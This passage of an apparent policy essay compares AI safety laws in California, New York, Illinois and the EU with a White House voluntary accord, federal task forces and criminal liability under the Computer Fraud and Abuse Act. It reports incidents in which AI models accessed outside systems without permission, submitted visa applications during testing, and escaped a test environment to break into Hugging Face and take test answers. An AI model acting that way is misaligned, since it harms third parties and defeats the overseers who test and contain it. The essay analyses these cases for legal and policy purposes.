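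The EU's AI Act is much broader, and only its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are comparable. The Act places further duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
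| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries at release; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries at release; file a disclosure statement every two years | California's duties, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Document the model and summarise its training data; for systemic risk, also test the model and reduce its risks |
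| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for disclosure statements | Attorney general; a state agency for disclosure statements | European Commission |
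| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Route of appeal | The attorney general must sue, so a court decides first; then the ordinary appeal courts | As in California | As in California | Court of Justice of the EU |
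| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

An American state attorney general must persuade a court before a developer owes anything for filing a report late or violating its framework, whereas the European Commission imposes the fine itself and the company must then go to court to challenge it. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

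The Commission's other powers may matter more than its fines. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power to examine a model themselves. Illinois comes closest with its audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and payment may not depend on the result. But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, which is easier than showing that a model is safe.

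### A serious incident at a $500 million developer

Under the three state laws, a developer with revenue of exactly $500 million must report incidents but would owe no fine for failing to do so, because the fines apply only to developers with revenue "in excess of" that amount. Suppose a company had revenue of $500,000,001 in 2027. In 2028 its model, acting without human supervision, carries out a cyberattack that destroys property worth $1.2 billion. The company discovers this at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

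If no lives are in immediate danger, the company must report in New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and in California within 15 days of the discovery. If the model has systemic risk under EU law, the company must also report to the Commission without undue delay. The company tells nobody, and the table gives the maximum fine for that one failure, assuming that all four laws apply. The EU figure uses an illustrative exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, at which €15 million is more than 3% of the company's revenue.

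| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Share of revenue | Maximum for a later violation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.2% | $1 million | 0.2% |
| New York | $1 million | 0.2% | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Illinois | $1 million | 0.2% | $3 million | 0.6% |
| EU | $17.25 million | 3.45% | No separate maximum | – |

The company would probably have broken more than one rule. If it also misled the public about the risk and ignored its own framework, it would have committed three violations in each state. California's maximum penalty would then be $3 million. New York's and Illinois's would each be $7 million if courts treated the second and third violations as later ones. Penalties across the three states could total $17 million, or 3.4% of revenue, close to the EU's maximum.

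These fines penalize a company for failing to report, making false statements or breaking its commitments, but not for the attack itself. A company that reported on time, told the truth and followed its framework would owe the three states nothing under these laws, even after $1.2 billion in damage. The victims could still sue, because all three laws leave other legal remedies in place. The EU's rules go further, since a provider could be fined for negligently failing to reduce a systemic risk.

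### Slow drafting and ageing thresholds

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 took effect more than a year later. Illinois will not require its first audits until 18 months after its governor signed the law. Amodei wrote in June that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly".

Deadlines can also slip after a law has passed. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. Companies that had prepared for the original high-risk date might reasonably complain that the law lacked the stability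 Fuller wanted.

The main reply to the objection that legislation is slow is that the first law takes longest. New York and Illinois were able to copy most of California's text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws now amount to a national standard in practice because developers will offer the same models across the country. This could change if the federal government succeeds in displacing state laws. Trump's June order came more quickly than a statute could have, but its framework for access to models is voluntary, so a slower law may still be the first measure that obliges a developer to do anything.

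Thresholds are a more serious weakness. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may eventually be as dangerous as today's frontier models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

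The other laws give officials somewhat more discretion. New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements without new legislation, and the European Commission can itself change the threshold for systemic risk. Delegation keeps a law up to date but makes it somewhat less predictable, because developers must follow the regulator as well as the statute. They will still usually get published rules and some notice, which an informal threat doesn't provide.

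### Whether the companies wrote the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Under Sacks's theory of regulatory capture, they would have done so to burden smaller rivals. The laws give that theory little support, because the expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish some basic facts about it, report critical incidents and respect whistleblowers, but it does not need a framework or an audit.

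Large companies could also capture a law by keeping it weak. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill from Anthropic. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The three states use the same thresholds to define catastrophic risk. A high bar is defensible for a power as drastic as blocking a model, but it would also leave Anthropic free to release models that might cause several hundred million dollars in damage.

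New York's law became milder before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature also defined large developers by the $500 million revenue threshold instead of by computing power. Hochul's stated concern was clarity, which does not explain the lower fines, though matching California's penalties might. Anyone can compare the two versions and ask their legislators about the difference.

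### Small fines and a short record

The state fines are even smaller relative to the revenue of the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover California's $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. If executives considered only the fine and the profit from releasing a model early, the American laws would hardly influence them.

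Besides fines, executives have to consider that a lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, and that customers and investors would notice a finding that the company had lied about catastrophic risk. Injured people could also cite a company's violation of its own framework as evidence of negligence in their own lawsuits. These pressures are plausible but hard to measure, and they depend on someone discovering the violation. Higher fines would be a simple improvement. Under New York's original figures, the maximum fine for one later violation would have been 6% of revenue in the $500 million example.

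Critics can also point out that a law deters little if nobody enforces it. New York's and Illinois's laws will not be in force until January 2027. As of early December 2026, only two enforcers could act: California's attorney general, who had been able to for eleven months, and the European Commission, which had been able to for four. Investigations of large companies often take longer than that, so even a total lack of fines so far would be weak evidence about whether the laws will work.

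The public also can't yet check how well companies are complying. California exempts incident reports from its public records law to protect trade secrets and security, so the state can refuse to release them. Its first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, will give anonymised totals, which may show how many incidents the state has reviewed but will not name the companies involved.

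## Voluntary commitments under the White House, and the case against both threats and new statutes

State fines are small, and the laws that impose them are recent. The Trump administration's alternative is to have the largest developers promise the White House that they will take precautions similar to those the state laws require. Officials can then press them to keep their word. Some civil-liberties and free-market writers distrust official pressure at least as much as regulation, and would rely instead on courts, contracts and a few narrow rules.

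Policy scholars call voluntary commitments a form of soft law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, contrasts soft law with hard law, which formally limits behaviour and has clear penalties. Soft law is less formal, changes more often and is harder to enforce.

### The Accord of 29 September 2026

The Accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

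Each company commits itself to four layers of controls:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways".
2. *An internal team.* Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
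3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking is a response to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

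Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the agreement relies on outside auditors.

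He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which may be the agency best placed to enforce parts of the Accord. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor checked its models, the FTC could treat this as deception. It could do little if a promise were so vague that nobody could show the company had broken it.

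Company law may give the board committee some force. Several signatories are Delaware corporations, whose directors can be liable to shareholders if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who ignored an alarming audit of an AI model might face a similar suit. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from an early release.

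### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. One of the three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC. If the FTC sued a signatory for breaking the Accord, Ferguson would be acting against a company he also deals with as a partner.

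The Force acted before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and the Force responded by telling AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

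Here the informal approach has an advantage over California's SB 53, which defines an incident so narrowly that Anthropic probably would not have had to report the visa applications. The Force could respond without waiting for a legislature to widen the definition. But a company can't tell from the warning how soon it must report an incident, or what will happen if it misses that deadline.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). His department has been in a dispute with Anthropic since January. A company may hesitate to send evidence of its own failures to officials who can punish it. American aviation dealt with this problem in the 1970s by having pilots report safety incidents to NASA instead of to their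 regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science and technology advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs those advisers. He had already declared, Basu reported, that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, so he may be lenient in judging whether they are.

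### Dates for auditors and standards

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
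| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check compliance |

(The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February.)

On 1 January, journalists can ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be awkward. They can't ask for the results, because the audits have no completion deadline. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies also promised controls for "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

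The order of the dates is also a little strange. Companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit, and to set those standards twelve days before the Force's deadline. An auditor hired early could help a company write better standards, but would then be checking standards it had helped write.

### How a promise can harden into a standard

Speed is the best argument for the Accord. If the companies keep to the December date, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, but its requirement does not start until 2028. Auditors who spend 2027 learning how to examine a frontier model could give Illinois, and perhaps Congress, methods that work.

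Voluntary standards have often become law. Coglianese (2022) explains that lawmakers can make a private code binding by referring to it in a statute or regulation. Many American states and cities have done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. California did something similar for AI when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the leading ones were already doing.

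Courts can also use an industry's standards to decide whether a company was careless, but they don't have to accept those standards as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

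Several signatories expect the Accord to lead to something firmer. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats earlier White House commitments as building blocks for a federal system. But Trump opposes legislation. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete".

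Barack Obama's White House tried a similar route for online privacy in 2012. Brookings' *Rulemaking and its discontents* describes the plan, under which companies, civil society groups and experts would write codes of conduct and the FTC would enforce them. The White House expected this to be faster than ordinary rulemaking. In 2015 it drafted a bill to put the plan into law, but Congress never passed it. Consumer groups walked out of talks on a facial recognition code the same year because industry representatives would not agree that companies should generally need consent to identify people.

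The industry could also set up a body with power over its members. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed the idea (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Clayton may let the industry create such a body (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). FINRA is private, but federal law requires most stockbrokers to join it, and the SEC oversees it. Without such a statute, an AI company could leave the body if it disliked a ruling.

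Smaller developers have reason to worry about who would write the rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials in August, and that the government annoyed smaller laboratories by keeping the resulting rulebook private. The Accord's text, by contrast, is public.

### What an auditor has to audit against

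An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, objects that without common standards, "examiners can't enforce them, and courts face greater uncertainty". It would have government scientists publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level.

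Suppose a company tests each new model with 50 questions about making biological weapons and delays release if the model answers more than 40 correctly. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and that the model scored 38. But the company chose the limit of 40, so the company decided that a model scoring 38 is safe enough to release.

The audit would still be useful because it would catch a company that skipped the test or lied about the score. Much of the objection also applies to Illinois's law, under which auditors check a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The objection therefore supports common standards more than it supports statutes in general.

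The choice of auditor matters too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings.

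Under the normal system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. AI companies that choose their own auditors could create the same conflict of interest. They may have less need to pressure an auditor than the plants did, though, because a company that writes its own standard can loosen it instead.

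### How companies kept their 2023 pledges

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. Their promises included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could use to run it. Some of the promises were vague. The companies said they would release weights "only when intended", but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that they gave no details of how they would decide.

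*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies broke them. It also can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did, since they might have taken some of the same steps anyway.

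*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out a clearer lapse. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results, despite having promised to publish such information. It published a card about three weeks later. The delay probably did little harm, but no official could have penalised Google for it.

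Older industries provide better comparisons. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies did. The programme may have made poor performers look respectable.

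The Accord has some advantages over both schemes because it involves only six companies, a few tasks with deadlines, and a president who is paying attention. Judging by this record, companies will probably take steps that outsiders can easily check, such as hiring an auditor. They are much less likely to take costly precautions that outsiders cannot see.

### Writers who distrust both threats and regulation

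A president's attention may make the Accord work, but some writers think it is part of the danger. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, became a prominent critic of the Pentagon during its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. In his essay *Clawed* (2026), he accepted that the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms and cancel its contract, but he objected to the Pentagon's attempt to punish the company by cutting it off from other businesses, which he saw as an attack on private property.

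The dispute also gives these writers an argument against new statutes. Congress gave the Pentagon the power to exclude suppliers to prevent sabotage by foreign adversaries, and officials used it against an American company that disagreed with them. If Congress let officials block dangerous models, a later administration might use that power against a company it disliked. Supporters of statutes can reply that hearings and appeals would make such abuse harder, and that officials have threatened companies without any new law.

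Civil-liberties groups have long worried about informal government pressure. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the National Rifle Association (NRA) in the *Vullo* case, though it disagreed with the NRA about guns, because a New York official had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the NRA over its views. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, is also suspicious of AI legislation. It argues that the First Amendment protects expression made with AI and that existing laws on fraud and defamation already cover many abuses. This argument is stronger against rules on what chatbots may say than against rules on models that hack hospitals.

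Free-market writers also argue that nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. The R Street Institute (2023) argued that eliminating the risks of algorithms is unrealistic and developing good ethical guidelines will take much trial and error. It therefore opposed "one-size-fits-all" rules imposed from above. Some of these writers view the Accord favorably. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered.

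One remedy would be a statute that binds officials instead of companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* that federal agencies issue many directives with little public knowledge or input. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to publish their guidance and take public comments on the most important documents, but Biden revoked the order on his first day in office. The institute wants Congress to put such requirements into law. Such a law could require the Force to publish its instructions on rogue behaviour and explain which of them, if any, a company must follow.

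### Liability in place of both

Many of these writers would leave harm by companies largely to the courts. Injured people can sue without an official's permission, and a judge hears both sides. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in California, alleging that it broke the state's computer-fraud law, Duball reports. They argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. Anthropic has warned potential investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

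Liability works badly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be worthwhile for society, but a company that cared only about money would not pay for it.

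Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the company took. The company would pay for near misses while it still had money. Judges usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so either they or a legislature would have to change the law. Courts would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, which is hard even for experts.

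In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed almost the opposite. Governments would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature could revise a law, and no president would directly choose which companies benefit. But developers might favour whichever body was easiest to satisfy, and people injured by a certified company's model could lose a legal claim. The plan would also need a new statute, because only legislation could give companies this protection from lawsuits.

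## What prosecutors can charge under existing law

Prosecutors can threaten a company's executives with prison, while lawsuits can make the company pay but can't jail anyone. Trump's claim to "tremendous" criminal power over AI companies therefore depends on what crimes prosecutors could charge when an AI system causes harm.

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which lawyers divide into several degrees. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI agent running over a weekend and it breaks into a hospital's records. If he wanted this to happen, he acted intentionally. If he was practically certain that it would, he acted knowingly. If he saw a serious risk and took it anyway, he was reckless. If he missed a risk that a careful engineer would have noticed, he was negligent.

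Most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge, as the legal forum Just Security explains. The defendant must have known the facts that made his conduct criminal, but need not have known that it was illegal. In some fields, such as export controls, prosecutors may have to show that he knew he was breaking the law. Accidents at AI companies will mostly come from recklessness or negligence, so many statutes that require knowledge won't cover them.

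### Whose mind counts in a company

Prosecutors establish a company's criminal intent through the intent of its employees. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose staff had paid illegal rebates. Federal courts now treat a company as guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden the conduct. If one engineer deliberately used an AI agent to steal a rival's data for his employer, prosecutors could charge the employer too.

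The rule is broad, but it applies only if an employee committed a crime. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense of a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Prosecutors therefore probably can't present a model's apparent aims as the company's intent.

Prosecutors may be able to prove what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury do this. The approach could help if one employee saw a warning and another, unaware of it, approved a risky test. But courts have been reluctant to attribute to a company an intent that no single employee had.

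### Willful blindness

Executives might try to protect themselves by not finding out what their systems do. The leading case on this concerns deep fryers. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that Pentalpha had been willfully blind to SEB's patent, which the law treats as equivalent to knowing about it. The test has two parts:

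1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

This was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and judges now use the test in criminal trials. The Court also distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, in which someone merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk.

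If a manager hears that the company's agents have probably got into another firm's network and switches off the logs so that nobody can confirm it, that would probably meet both parts of the test. A company that never thought to check its logs would meet neither, however careless it was.

The first part also excludes many of the risks that worry AI researchers. A developer who believes that a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster does not believe that one is highly probable, even if it could kill millions of people. The doctrine also concerns facts that already exist, such as a patent or a break-in, so it fits a company that ignores what its model is doing now much better than one that takes a risk on what the model will do later.

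### The Super Intelligence Task Force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from Clayton's Super Intelligence Force at the White House. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the task force. It targets foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a summary of the department's press release.

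Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the task force will also set priorities and write rules for AI prosecutions, and that it has absorbed the unit that challenges state AI laws. The department did not disclose the task force's staff or budget. Most of the launch statements were about criminals who misuse AI, but Weiss also wanted to ensure that companies have "vigorous internal controls" so that their technology behaves as intended.

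On the same day, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the men used AI to imitate executives and lawyers on calls and tricked employees at companies around the world into wiring about $129 million. Each man faces seven counts of fraud, identity theft, money laundering or conspiracy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). None of them has stood trial yet, and they were awaiting extradition from Spain and Britain.

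The case supports part of Trump's argument. Congress passed the wire fraud statute in 1952, and it covers fraud using a cloned voice as well as fraud using a forged telegram. But the indictment concerns people who allegedly used AI, not a company that made it, and the press release did not name the tools. Police had arrested all three men by 7 September, so the case shows little about what the new task force adds.

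Charging the developer of a tool that criminals use would be much harder. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must know about the crime in advance and intend to help commit it. A company that sells software designed for fraud might qualify as an accomplice, but one that knows only that some of its many customers are probably criminals usually would not.

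### The guidance of 3 December

Four weeks later the Justice Department published a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memo is much more modest than Trump's posts. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology, test or record. The department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness.

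The memo matters most to a company already under investigation. Prosecutors will consider whether its leaders understood the risks of AI and set up suitable controls. The company should be able to explain what its systems are allowed to do, how it tracks risks and how managers learn of incidents. Instructing a model to "follow the law" is not enough. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), Weiss recommended limiting agents' authority, monitoring them in real time and welcoming independent tests.

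Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sound programme even if the programme failed to prevent a crime. Detecting the problem in time to fix it and reporting it voluntarily can count strongly in the company's favour. A company that investigates its own models may produce evidence that it knew about a danger, so its lawyers might prefer that it didn't investigate. The prospect of credit makes investigating safer, although under the memo prosecutors "may" give credit but don't have to.

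Under Biden, a U.S. Department of Justice document already required prosecutors to evaluate how well companies manage AI risks. The memo adds a reference to the internal controls in the Accord. A signatory that neglected the controls it had promised might therefore get less credit, which gives a voluntary commitment a little legal weight.

But credit matters only if there is a crime to charge. A developer commits no offence just by lacking a compliance programme, and the department could not have changed that with a memo. Trump's own Attorney General wrote in *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) that guidance is unlawful if it substitutes for formal rulemaking.

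### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of existing law because no human seems to have wanted it. Nobody has proved that anyone at OpenAI committed a crime. A prosecutor considering a charge would have to compare the facts with the elements of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

According to OpenAI (2026), the incident happened while it was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the test in what it called a highly isolated environment, without some of the safeguards it applies to released models. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in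 on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

The two closest offences in the Act both require intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. One also requires obtaining information from the computer, and the other requires recklessly causing damage.

The Act defines a "protected computer" to include any computer used in interstate commerce. That covers practically every machine on the internet, including Hugging Face's servers.

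*No authorisation.* This is also straightforward, since Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's models into its internal systems.

OpenAI wrote that the models obtained test solutions from a Hugging Face database, and those solutions count as information under the Act. It is less certain that the models caused damage, because the Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file may not harm either.

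Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a prosecutor must show that the accused person or company accessed the computer. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amazon was unlikely to win its case to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site. The court reasoned that the customer who gave the agent its task, rather than Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

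That ruling helps developers whose customers direct their agents. It may help OpenAI less, because OpenAI, not a customer, set the task. But the court also warned against expanding liability under an anti-hacking statute to new technologies, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal judges in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

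A charge would probably fail on intent. Prosecutors would need a person who intended the access to Hugging Face's system, and according to OpenAI, its staff wanted the models to attack targets inside the test. The legal news site Above the Law points out that the models were certainly trying to get into the system on purpose. That seems right in everyday language, but prosecutors can't put a model on trial, and no court has held that a model's purpose counts as its developer's.

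Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Act's recklessness clause offers a way around this. A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But "recklessly" in that clause applies to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so proving that OpenAI took a foolish risk would not be enough.

They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many more computers than he had expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended unauthorised access, not damage. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its models. The case would help a prosecutor argue that unexpected damage is no defence,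 but the prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the unauthorised access.

The Act's history supports the same conclusion. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the main provision on access. The Senate committee said it wanted to punish people who clearly intended to enter someone else's files, not people who got in by mistake or carelessness. The change also makes willful blindness less useful to prosecutors, because the doctrine can substitute for knowledge but probably not for intent.

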